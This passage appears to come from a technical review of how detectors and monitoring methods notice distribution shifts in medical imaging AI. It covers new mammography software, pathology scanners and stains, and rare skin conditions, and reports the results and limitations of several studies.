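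The paper shows sensitivity and specificity in graphs and lists Youden's index, which is their sum minus 1. On images from IMS Giotto equipment in Hungary, the correction raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. Sensitivity and specificity therefore added up to about 130% before the correction and 165% after it, or about 83% each if they were then equal. The Hungarian images also came from a different population, so the equipment may not have caused the whole shift.

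Youden's index hardly changed for the other two manufacturers, from 0.599 to 0.594 for Siemens and from 0.644 to 0.640 for GE. On these images, the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but didn't increase their sum. The index stays the same when one rises by as much as the other falls. For example, a system with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same index, 0.60, as one with 80% for both.

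As few as 250 cases from the new equipment were enough to fit the correction, but Roschewitz and colleagues recommend about 500, which many screening sites collect within days. They also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, and refitted the correction each week to cases from the previous two weeks. In the first week after a sudden update, the correction would still be based entirely on images from before the update, but in the simulation it soon adapted.

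The method adjusts the scores to return the recall rate to its old level. If the rate rises because more women have cancer, the method will lower their scores and hide the increase. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore assume that prevalence stays roughly the same, and suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can look for other causes. The method also cannot help if the new images make cancers harder to distinguish, because it never changes the order of the scores.

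### Control charts for radiology images

Another way to notice a change is to monitor the images themselves. In the FDA-led study *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) combined feature distances with control charts, which factories use to detect changes in a production process.

They compared three ways of obtaining features: an autoencoder, an ordinary classifier, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar features and different images different ones. They then measured how far each image's features lay from the average for in-distribution images, using either cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance. The detector flagged an image if this measure was more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data.

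The table shows results for the best combination reported in each test. Sensitivity is the share of OOD images that the detector flagged, and specificity is the share of in-distribution images that it accepted.

| In-distribution images | OOD images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices seen from the front or side | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% |
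| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| American chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 82.6% |

The first two tests are easy because a radiographer would recognise a wrong view or a wrong type of examination at a glance, and the image header often records it. The CT test also included labelled examples of the wrong views for training. Even so, the autoencoder caught only 1.4% of them with cosine similarity and 0.3% with Mahalanobis distance. With the other two networks, switching distance measures changed sensitivity by at most two percentage points, so the choice of features mattered much more.

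The last two tests are harder because all the images are chest X-rays. The test with images from the Spanish hospital is the closest of the four to a change of scanner, but the hospital's patients and working practices may also have differed from the American ones. The detector could have responded to any of these differences. The study did not test whether a diagnostic system performed worse on the Spanish images.

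The detector also raised many false alarms in the harder tests. It flagged 15% of adult X-rays in the test with children, whereas limits of three standard deviations would wrongly flag only about 0.3% of familiar images if the distances followed a normal distribution. If a hospital took 96 adult X-rays and four children's X-rays in a day, the detector would on average flag about 14 of the adult X-rays and three of the children's.

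For streams of images, Zamzmi and colleagues averaged the measure over each day and used a cumulative sum chart, known as CUSUM. It adds up small deviations that would not be unusual on their own. For upward changes, the running total S on day i is:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

Here x is the day's measurement, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. A matching total tracks downward changes. The chart raises an alarm when either total is further from zero than a limit h, which is often four standard deviations.

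Suppose the daily measurement rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Half of that rise is within the allowance, so the CUSUM total grows by 0.5 each day and passes the limit of 4 on the ninth day. A chart that only checks whether each day lies beyond three standard deviations would take about 44 days on average to raise an alarm. CUSUM is faster because its total includes the deviations from previous days.

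Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were out-of-distribution. In the second month, 3% to 5% were wrong CT views in one simulation, and 2% to 4% were the wrong type of examination in another. CUSUM detected the wrong CT views after two days and the wrong examinations on the first day. The three-standard-deviation chart first flagged the CT change on day 34 and missed it on most later days. CUSUM also quickly detected a change in which 3% to 5% of the images came from children, but it had raised false alarms before that change.

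The comparison may exaggerate CUSUM's advantage over the simpler chart. The paper describes limits based on the spread of single images, even for daily averages. Daily averages vary much less than single images, so narrower limits could have made the simpler chart more sensitive.

These simulations mixed a few very unusual images into an otherwise normal stream, whereas the Scottish upgrade affected the processing of every new image from a machine. The researchers described their work as a proof of concept and planned to test it on real hospital data with actual dates.

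### Tests with real equipment

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have tested a detector during a real change of scanner, protocol or reconstruction software. Several others have measured how equipment affects an AI system, but their results don't show whether a detector would have flagged the change.

*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025) examined a real software update for breast ultrasound scans that measure tissue stiffness. Some models performed well with the new software, but others did not. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three mammography devices. It compared a single threshold for all devices with a separate threshold for each.

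Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services but needed a new threshold when it moved to working clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, reports that a trial at 12 British sites found a distribution shift that required the change. The trial covered 9,266 cases and did not affect care.

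Studies of detectors often rely on artificial changes rather than real ones. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) added effects such as blurring, stripes and noise to scans. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study of monitoring across sites, also used simulation.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by using real differences in scan settings. It divides head and neck CT scans from 2,366 cancer patients into in-distribution and OOD groups according to recorded settings, including slice thickness, exposure time and X-ray tube current. But the two groups contain different patients, so a detector may also respond to differences unrelated to the settings.

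Comparing two versions of the same scan avoids that problem. A CT scanner uses a filter called a kernel to turn measurements into images. A soft kernel gives smoother images, while a sharp one emphasises edges and noise. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) compared paired soft and sharp images from four manufacturers, with 737 matched lung nodules. The kernel made the AI's measurements of nodules unstable, while noise made it less reliable at finding them. The image headers did not reveal these effects.

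The study also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the kernel that produced an image from the AI's internal features. The classifier learned to distinguish soft from sharp images using scans from three manufacturers, then was tested on scans from the fourth. This is a useful test of whether a monitor could work on an unfamiliar make of scanner, but the classifier was trained on examples of both kernels, so it detects one known change.

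### Visible changes and harmful changes

A detector can detect a harmless change and miss one that matters. Suppose a screening system uses two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and recalls a woman when the first feature is above 2, which happens for 2.3% of women. A detector monitors both features and flags the 5% of images with the largest Mahalanobis distances.

If a new scanner raises the second feature by 3, the detector will flag about 77% of images, even though the system's recalls don't change. If a software update instead raises the first feature by 0.5, recalls will almost triple, to 6.7%, but the detector will flag only about 7% of images.

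Monitoring a stream of images solves this problem only if the hospital monitors the right quantity. With batches of 100 women, the update moves the average of the first feature by five standard errors, which is easy to detect. But it moves the average squared Mahalanobis distance by only 1.25 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. In this example, monitoring the system's output works much better than monitoring how unfamiliar the images are.

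Researchers also disagree about which changes a detector should flag. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) presents a detector designed to recognise changes in how X-rays are made. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) treats flags caused only by a new scanner as false alarms. Its detector rarely flagged CT scans merely because they came from an unfamiliar manufacturer or differed in the use of contrast dye. It more often flagged scans made with one group of reconstruction kernels, which the researchers attributed to other differences in how those scans were made.

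Either approach can be right, depending on whether the new scanner makes the AI system perform worse. Monitoring studies therefore need to measure the system's errors as well as changes in the images. The same distinction appears in the title of *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitoring for chest X-rays.

A hospital could also check whether the scanner's software has changed, rather than judge the images. This would have identified the Scottish upgrade on the first day, but equipment varies so much that it could raise many alarms. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024, and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines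 used 80% of the standard radiation dose, while others used 150%.

The software version doesn't fully describe how a machine processes images. Among 26 Hologic machines the team followed from 2011 to 2024, those in the same version group had up to five different combinations of processing settings. Manufacturers also store these settings in different parts of the header, often as codes with no published key. The Scottish upgrade is also hard to identify. Mackenzie and colleagues give its version as 1.10.0.412 and describe a fourfold rise in recalls, while the researchers who tested Mia recorded version 1.8 and a threefold rise.

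The audit did not test any AI system, so it cannot show which of these differences matter. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use a local set of images with known diagnoses to adjust an AI system's threshold. They also warn that hospitals sometimes cannot reverse a software update that turns out to have made the AI less effective.

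## Do detectors notice new scanners, stains and tumours in pathology?

Pathology images depend on even more equipment and manual work than mammograms. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue, embed it in paraffin and cut it into very thin slices. They put a slice on a glass slide and stain it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope lens.

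Each of these steps affects the image in ways that have nothing to do with disease. A thicker slice takes up more dye, and laboratories use different recipes and staining times. Scanners differ in their lamps, lenses, sensors and colour correction. Slides may also have folds, air bubbles or pen marks. A network can learn to use these differences. For example, if most of the cancers in its training data came from one hospital, it may predict cancer partly from that hospital's shade of pink.

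### From tiles to a slide

At a common resolution of 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a 20 by 15 millimetre piece of tissue fills 1.2 billion pixels. This is far too many for an ordinary network, so developers cut the slide into tiles. If each tile is 512 pixels wide, the detector would produce about 4,600 unfamiliarity scores, one per tile, but the laboratory needs one decision for the slide.

Averaging tile scores across a slide works well for detecting a new stain or scanner, because the change affects every tile. But it can hide a small tumour, just as averaging reconstruction error over an image can hide a small lesion. If an unfamiliar tumour covers 46 of a slide's 4,600 tiles and raises their scores by three standard deviations, the slide's average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations.

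Using the highest tile score instead would flag the tumour, but also many ordinary slides. Even if only one familiar tile in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a familiar slide with 4,600 independent tiles has a 99% chance of having at least one above it.

Other methods lie between these extremes. Some average only the few highest scores, while others weight the tiles by how much they influenced the diagnosis. Jasper Linmans and colleagues proposed applying a threshold to the entropy of each tile's probabilities. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* objects that the right threshold depends on the task, which makes the method harder to use for other tasks.

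### A lymphoma system on another hospital's slides

Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, tested a system that estimated its own uncertainty. It distinguished follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from follicular hyperplasia, a benign enlargement of the lymph nodes that can look very similar. The slides came from 378 lymph nodes, 197 with lymphoma and 181 with hyperplasia.

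The system averaged its predictions over all the tiles of a slide, which suits follicular lymphoma because the disease usually affects nearly the whole specimen. The system classified 91% of test tiles correctly. Its AUROC for diagnosing whole slides was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the resolution. This AUROC measures how well the system ranks lymphoma slides above hyperplasia slides.

Syrykh and colleagues estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, measuring how much the predictions varied between runs. This worked well on familiar slides. At two of the resolutions, after the most uncertain 10% of slides were set aside, the system found every remaining lymphoma with about 2% false alarms.

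They then trained new models only on slides from their own hospital in Toulouse. These models had an AUC of 1.0 on validation slides from Toulouse, but only 0.63 to 0.69 on a test that included slides from Dijon. The study lists a single scanner for all its slides, so the drop probably came from differences in how the two laboratories prepared and stained the tissue.

The uncertainty estimate did respond to the change. A threshold that rejected at most 10% of predictions on Toulouse slides rejected more than half of those on Dijon slides. But Syrykh and colleagues found that the predictions that passed were 63% to 69% accurate, the same as for the whole test set. If the check passed 50 of 100 Dijon slides, about 17 of those 50 would get a wrong diagnosis with no warning.

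The same threshold would work much better on groups of slides than on single slides. In a batch of 20, it would flag about two slides if the batch came from Toulouse and ten if it came from Dijon. An alarm triggered by seven or more flags would sound for about 94% of Dijon batches and about one in 400 Toulouse batches. Syrykh and colleagues also considered the variance more useful for judging a set of cases than for separating individual slides.

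The test was small and its design is not entirely clear. The methods section lists 24 lymphoma cases from each hospital but no hyperplasia cases, which are also needed to calculate an AUC. If half the lymphomas came from Toulouse, performance on the Dijon slides alone may have been even worse than the published figures.

The main experiment mixed slides from both hospitals, but all the hyperplasia slides came from Toulouse, so any sign that a slide came from Dijon was also a sign of lymphoma. The AUC of 0.99 may therefore be too high. Syrykh and colleagues concluded that training on slides from several centres solved the problem of differences between laboratories, but this experiment cannot show whether the system learned to ignore those differences or to use them.

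The researchers also tested 65 slides of other small B-cell lymphomas, such as mantle cell lymphoma, which the system had not been trained on. The system labelled every slide as follicular lymphoma or hyperplasia, but its uncertainty tended to be higher than usual. A difference between hospitals is unlikely to explain this, because all the slides came from patients diagnosed in Toulouse. The study shows the higher uncertainty in graphs and gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how many of the 65 slides an uncertainty threshold would have caught.

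Later studies differ on how much such estimates help. In 2022, *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* found that dropout was the least suitable of the methods compared. Ensembles did best, closely followed by a method that compares predictions for altered copies of the same image. But the gain over ordinary softmax confidence was "quite limited".

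*Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2023) found that rejecting the most uncertain images reliably increased accuracy, even on out-of-distribution data. Failures like the one in Dijon are therefore not inevitable, but a laboratory cannot assume that it will get the benchmark's results on its own slides.

### Unfamiliar tissue and tumours

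Ensembles require a lot of computation in pathology because every network has to process thousands of tiles per slide. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) proposed a single network with several output heads, which needs less computation because the heads share most of it. Disagreement among the heads serves as the uncertainty estimate. In 2023, Linmans and colleagues compared the main uncertainty methods on breast and prostate slides, testing whether the methods could detect foreign tissue.

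Some of this early work used fairly easy tests. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* gives the example of healthy colon tissue as the outlier for a system trained on prostate cancer. A laboratory is more likely to need to detect an unusual tumour in the expected organ.

The group's next study, *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024), used a diffusion model to reconstruct each tile and compared the result with the original. The model tended to replace abnormal tissue with tissue that looked more benign.

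The researchers tested this method on the full test set of Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph-node slides, some containing breast cancer that has spread. Its best AUROCs on two tasks that involved scoring individual tiles were 0.94 and 0.87. Both were higher than those of the other methods that learned without labels, but well below those of networks trained on labelled examples.

An AUROC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of ordinary tiles score as more unfamiliar than a given abnormal tile. On a slide with 1,000 ordinary tiles, about 60 would rank above a typical tumour tile, or about 130 if the AUROC were 0.87. A pathologist who checked the highest-scoring tiles first might have to look at many harmless ones before reaching a small tumour.

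*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* proposes ZIO, a detector for whole slides. It uses a foundation model trained on pathology images paired with text, so that a picture of a tumour and the tumour's name produce similar features. For each known disease, ZIO combines the features of one example slide with those of phrases naming the disease. It then measures how similar a new slide is to the closest known disease and treats the slide as unfamiliar if the similarity is low.

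The researchers tested ZIO as a safeguard for a system that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer. They compared it with 40 other detectors that used features from the same foundation model. The table shows the share of OOD slides that each of three detectors wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar slides (FPR95).

| OOD slides | ZIO | Mahalanobis | Energy |
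|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody stain instead of the usual dyes | 0.1% | 53% | 76% |
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 5% | 33% | 86% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 19% | 51% | 78% |
| Breast cancer | 23% | 42% | 83% |

In the first row, the energy detector accepted three quarters of the slides with antibody stains, even though they look obviously different from ordinary slides. The classifier had learned only to separate two lung cancers, so its raw scores gave little sign of the new stain.

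The researchers also tested a tile-level version of ZIO, which based each slide's score on the ten tiles that most resembled a known disease. This prevents fat or healthy tissue from making an ordinary cancer slide look unfamiliar, but it also lets a slide pass even if only a few of its tiles resemble lung cancer. On one collection of colon cancer slides, the tile-level version accepted 80%, compared with 6% for the whole-slide version. The two versions used different foundation models, so the way they combined tiles may not explain the whole gap. On one collection of pancreatic cancer slides, the tile-level version accepted 16% and the whole-slide version 19%, but on another, the tile-level version accepted 53% and the whole-slide version 17%.

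Rare lung cancers were harder to detect than cancers from other organs. ZIO had an AUROC of 0.87 for them, compared with 0.80 for the next-best method in that test. However, the familiar slides and the rare cancers came from different public collections, so the detectors may have partly responded to differences in how hospitals prepared the slides. The 0.87 may therefore overstate how well ZIO would find a rare cancer among slides from a single laboratory.

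### Checking a new site before trusting the output

A hospital that is about to install a system can examine a group of its own slides first. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested one method on prostate biopsies. Conformal prediction compares a new biopsy with a calibration set of biopsies whose diagnoses are known. For each possible diagnosis, it computes:

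p = (1 + calibration biopsies with that diagnosis that fit it at least as poorly) / (1 + all calibration biopsies with that diagnosis)

Suppose only four of 999 benign calibration biopsies fit the benign class as poorly as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With an error limit of 1%, the method rules out "benign". If exactly one diagnosis remains, the system reports it. If none or several remain, it flags the biopsy as unreliable.

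With conformal prediction, the system made one wrong prediction about cancer in 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanner, compared with 14 without it. But it flagged 175 of the biopsies (22%) as unreliable.

The error limit holds only if the new biopsies come from the same source as the calibration set, so a change of scanner can make it fail. Olsson and colleagues found that small samples were enough to reveal systematic differences that made the predictions worse. They used 49 biopsies where the scanner differed, 10 where the laboratory and scanner differed, and 12 where the laboratory, scanner and pathologists all differed.

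In *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how much performance a system would lose at a new site, without using any new diagnoses. They trained ten models to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, using 770 slides from the Camelyon collection. They then compared how the models performed on 629 other Camelyon slides and on 302 slides from a hospital in another country.

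The models gave each tile an attention score, which determined how much it influenced the diagnosis. For each slide, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues averaged the features of the 64 tiles with the highest attention. They then compared the two groups of slides using the Fréchet distance:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here μ is the mean of the features in each group, C is their covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The distance therefore changes when slides become more varied, even if the mean stays the same.

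They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for guessing. For example, a system that finds 32 of 40 cancers and raises 6 false alarms on 60 healthy slides has an MCC of 0.71. Unlike AUC, MCC depends on the threshold for calling a slide cancerous.

At the new hospital, AUC was slightly higher than on the Camelyon slides (0.89 compared with 0.87), but MCC was lower. The models could still rank the slides, but their thresholds no longer suited the new hospital's slides. Performance fell most on slides from patients who had more extensive lymph-node surgery, some of whom had already started treatment. MCC was also lower for lobular cancer, a rarer type that is harder to diagnose, than for the common ductal type (0.61 compared with 0.72).

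The table shows how closely several measures of change tracked the loss in MCC. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure of change | Average correlation with lost performance |
|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 64 tiles with most attention | 0.70 |
| Fréchet distance, last hidden layer | 0.61 |
| Representation shift, 64 tiles with most attention | 0.56 |
| Fréchet distance, average of all tiles | 0.49 |
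| Deep ensemble uncertainty | 0.45 |
| Change in softmax confidence | −0.29 |

On average, softmax confidence changed in the wrong direction, although the result varied greatly between models. The Fréchet distance performed better when it was computed mainly from the tiles that influenced the diagnosis than when it averaged all tiles. A change in the surrounding fat, for example, matters little if the fat doesn't influence the diagnosis.

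The figure of 0.70 is uncertain because each model's correlation appears to rest on only five groups of slides, all from the same 302. If the two quantities were unrelated, five points would still show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in five. The team also chose 64 tiles because that number gave the best result on these data.

The distance also cannot show whether a change is harmful. The models did better on the new hospital's ductal cancers than on the Camelyon slides, so a large distance there would have been a false alarm. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues left this problem for future work. For now, a large distance is best treated as a reason to check a sample of diagnoses before relying on the system.

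### Do foundation models remove the scanner effect?

Many newer pathology systems build on foundation models. Developers hoped that training these models on varied slides would make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some sensitivity remains.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that the medical centre affected their features to widely varying degrees. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested models on images from several scanners and found that scanner bias remained. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), PathoROB, a larger benchmark with data from 34 centres, showed similar effects in 20 models.

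The 2026 paper also describes an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the calibration of the probabilities changed with the scanner. Neither a larger model nor more training data reliably prevented this. For example, a system might give two cancers scores of 0.70 and 0.60 and two benign slides 0.40 and 0.30. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.15, the order and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.50 now misses the cancer that originally scored 0.60.

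*HERO* (2026) points out that a foundation model's features pass this sensitivity on to any system that uses them. A detector can also use these features to notice a new scanner. In OpenMIBOOD, a detector that used features from many layers caught tiles from new scanners almost perfectly, while softmax confidence did little better than guessing. But a strong scanner effect can hide a weaker sign of disease. If two healthy tiles from different scanners differ more than a healthy tile and a tumour tile from the same scanner, a detector will mostly sort slides by scanner.

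Several teams are trying to remove the effect with further training. The method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses tiles that show the same spot of tissue with different scanners and stains. Training makes the features of these tiles more alike, so the network has to rely on the tissue. The method needs no diagnostic labels and adjusts only a small number of added parameters. Carloni and colleagues apply a similar idea while training a model for a specific diagnostic task, and report that it reduces scanner bias.

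If such training succeeds, a detector that uses the corrected features will no longer flag images because they come from a new scanner. The laboratory would then get fewer needless flags, which would be an improvement as long as the diagnoses really are unaffected. But if the correction fails on a scanner that was absent from the matched tiles, the detector could miss the change for the same reason. The system could avoid this by using the corrected features for diagnosis and the original ones for detection.

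It is also unclear how much correcting tiles improves diagnoses. *HERO* notes that current evaluations measure robustness on tiles, and that the field still lacks tests of whole-slide predictions across institutions. Combining tiles might cancel out small differences between them, but a new stain shifts thousands of tiles in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shift.

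## Do detectors notice a disease the system never learned?

A new disease may alter only a small part of a few patients' images, whereas a new scanner or stain usually alters every image. Dermatology is a good field for studying this problem because it has hundreds of rare conditions, most with too few photographs to train a classifier. In one collection from clinics in California and Hawaii, 26 common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases and hundreds of others for the rest. A classifier trained only on those 26 will misdiagnose about one patient in five, even if it identifies them perfectly.

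### Training on some rare conditions to detect others

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google, 2021) used 14,427 cases from this collection to test whether a detector could detect rare conditions absent from its training data. Medical assistants had taken up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The study treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar and the other 199 as outliers.

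The researchers used 68 of the outlier conditions for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. The test contained 1,192 familiar cases and 937 outlier cases. None of its outlier conditions appeared in training, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising rare diseases. Roy and colleagues note that the test may underestimate how well a detector would do in a real clinic, which would also see some of the rare conditions from the training set.

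Developers often give a classifier one extra class for all the training outliers. This forces the network to put rashes, hair loss and nail problems into the same group, although they look nothing alike. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 training outliers its own class, even if it had only one or two cases. Their detector adds up the probabilities of these classes:

unfamiliarity = p(outlier class 1) + … + p(outlier class 68)

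For example, the network might give an unfamiliar rash a 30% probability of being eczema, 10% for all the other common conditions combined, and no more than 2% for any single outlier class. Eczema would be the most likely diagnosis, but the outlier classes would add up to 60%, enough to flag the case.

They also added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −log p(correct condition) − λ × log p(correct group)

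The two groups are common conditions, which count as familiar, and rare conditions, which count as outliers. Training penalises the network less for confusing two rare conditions than for mistaking a rare condition for a common one. For example, the network might give the correct rare condition a probability of only 10%. If it gives other rare conditions 50% and common conditions 40%, the loss term −log p(correct group) is 0.51. If it gives common conditions the full remaining 90%, the term is 2.30.

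The table compares the results. All the detectors except the ensemble used the same type of pretrained network.

| Detector | Trained with outliers | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.68 | 69% |
| Softmax | No | 0.72 | 69% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.73 | 68% |
| One outlier class | Yes | 0.76 | 73% |
| 68 outlier classes | Yes | 0.78 | 76% |
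| 68 outlier classes and group term (λ = 0.1) | Yes | 0.79 | 74% |
| Ensemble of five networks | Yes | 0.83 | 76% |

The group term helps only when its weight, λ, is small. With λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.71 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 51%. The ensemble combined networks trained on everyday photographs with others also trained on unlabelled skin images.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax, although it usually did better in the OpenMIBOOD comparison. Roy and colleagues suggest that they had too few cases to estimate the distance well. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 262,144 entries, while some of the common conditions had only about 80 training cases. Another possible reason is that images of the common and rare conditions came from the same group of clinics, so the detector had to recognise the disease itself and could not rely on differences in equipment.

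The AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 outlier conditions in the training data to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect that more conditions might help, but the gains were already shrinking. The number of cases also grew from 230 to 1,111, so the improvement could come from more varied outliers, more images or both.

The ensemble was best at detecting rare conditions that can cause permanent impairment or death if untreated, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for low-risk ones. However, the test had only 64 high-risk cases, and only 18 outlier cases known to be from people with the darkest skin.

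Even the ensemble had a false positive rate of 61% at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). The paper does not specify whether rare or common conditions count as positives. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have rare conditions, a threshold that catches 95% of those patients would needlessly flag about 490 others. If the threshold instead accepts 95% of patients with common conditions, the detector would miss about 120 patients with rare ones.

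### Putting a price on each mistake

Choosing between needless flags and missed diseases requires deciding how bad each is. Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, whether the patient's condition was common or rare. They assigned 0.5 to declining to diagnose a common condition, because the patient could still seek advice elsewhere, and 0 to correct diagnoses and correct refusals.

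These prices imply a rule for when to decline. Let p be the probability that a patient has one of the common conditions, and a the system's accuracy on those conditions. The average costs are then:

cost of answering = 1 − p × a

cost of declining = 0.5 × p

Declining has a lower expected penalty than answering when p, the probability that the condition is not rare, is below 1/(a + 0.5), where a is the system's accuracy. With an accuracy of 76%, that limit is about 79%, so the system should decline once the chance of a rare condition exceeds 21%. A rule this cautious catches most rare conditions. In the test, the ensemble's total penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of them.

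That 92% would not suit every clinic. Outliers made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the original collection. In a clinic where rare conditions are less common than in the test set, a larger share of refusals would affect patients the system could have diagnosed correctly. The best threshold there would therefore flag fewer images and miss more of the rare diseases.

The penalty is also the same for missing a life-threatening disease as for missing a harmless rash. Roy and colleagues call the penalties rough approximations that a dermatologist checked. A hospital could use the same method with its own penalties. If it penalized a wrong diagnosis ten times as heavily as a needless refusal, instead of twice as heavily, the system should decline far more often.

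### What algorithms called unfamiliar skin lesions

In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public challenge in which algorithms had to recognise unfamiliar lesions without official training examples of them. The organisers gave developers 25,331 images of eight conditions, from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona. All were close-ups taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying device that reduces reflections from the skin.

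The test set had 8,238 images, some of which showed scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions outside the eight classes. Algorithms were supposed to put these in a ninth class. Researchers still use this test set. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, published in June 2026, counts 2,047 images in the ninth class, a quarter of the total.

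Some teams used the entropy of the probabilities, and others let their models reject all eight classes. The winning team trained a model on images it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes, but its algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar lesions (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*).

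On average, the top 25 algorithms put 11% of the unfamiliar lesions in the ninth class. They classified 47% as cancer (32% as basal cell carcinoma, 8% as melanoma and 7% as squamous cell carcinoma), although most of these lesions were benign. If doctors had relied on the algorithms to decide whom to biopsy, many patients would have had unnecessary procedures.

The top 25 algorithms put 11% of unfamiliar lesions in the ninth class, but only about 2% of ordinary moles and 8% of squamous cell carcinomas. Combalia and colleagues compare the 11% with random guessing among nine classes, although random guessing would put 11% of every condition in the ninth. The algorithms' outputs therefore contained some information about which lesions were unfamiliar, but far too little for safe use.

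The scoring gave teams little reason to get better at recognising unfamiliar lesions. The organisers ranked algorithms by average accuracy across the nine classes, so these lesions counted for only a ninth of the score, although they made up a quarter of the images. If the winning algorithm had recognised 26% of them instead of 1.6%, its score would have risen by 2.7 percentage points. A drop of about 3 points in its average accuracy on the eight known conditions would have cancelled that gain.

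In a separate comparison, 18 dermatologists gave 2,460 diagnoses for a sample of the test images. They recognised 26% of the unfamiliar lesions, while the algorithms averaged 6%. The top three algorithms correctly identified 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70% for the dermatologists. Part of that advantage may come from calling too many lesions basal cell carcinoma, which also catches more of the real ones.

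### Why similar diseases are hard to detect

The mistakes in the ISIC challenge depended on what the lesions looked like. Basal cell carcinomas are often pink, and the top 25 algorithms gave that diagnosis to 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory conditions such as eczema, which are often pink too. For normal variations such as darker patches of skin, the most common wrong diagnosis was melanoma (31%).

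Detectors notice a wrong body part much more easily than an unfamiliar disease. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) divides outliers into images unrelated to the system's task, incorrectly prepared images and images of diseases missing from the training data. For a chest X-ray system, examples would be a wrist X-ray, a chest X-ray taken from the side and a frontal chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar lung disease.

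In a system trained on chest X-rays, almost any set of features will reveal a wrist X-ray, because its outline and bones are different. An unfamiliar pneumonia is harder to detect because the X-ray shows the same ribs, heart and diaphragm as other chest X-rays. Only the cloudy patches in the lungs may differ, and those also vary among patients with the same disease.

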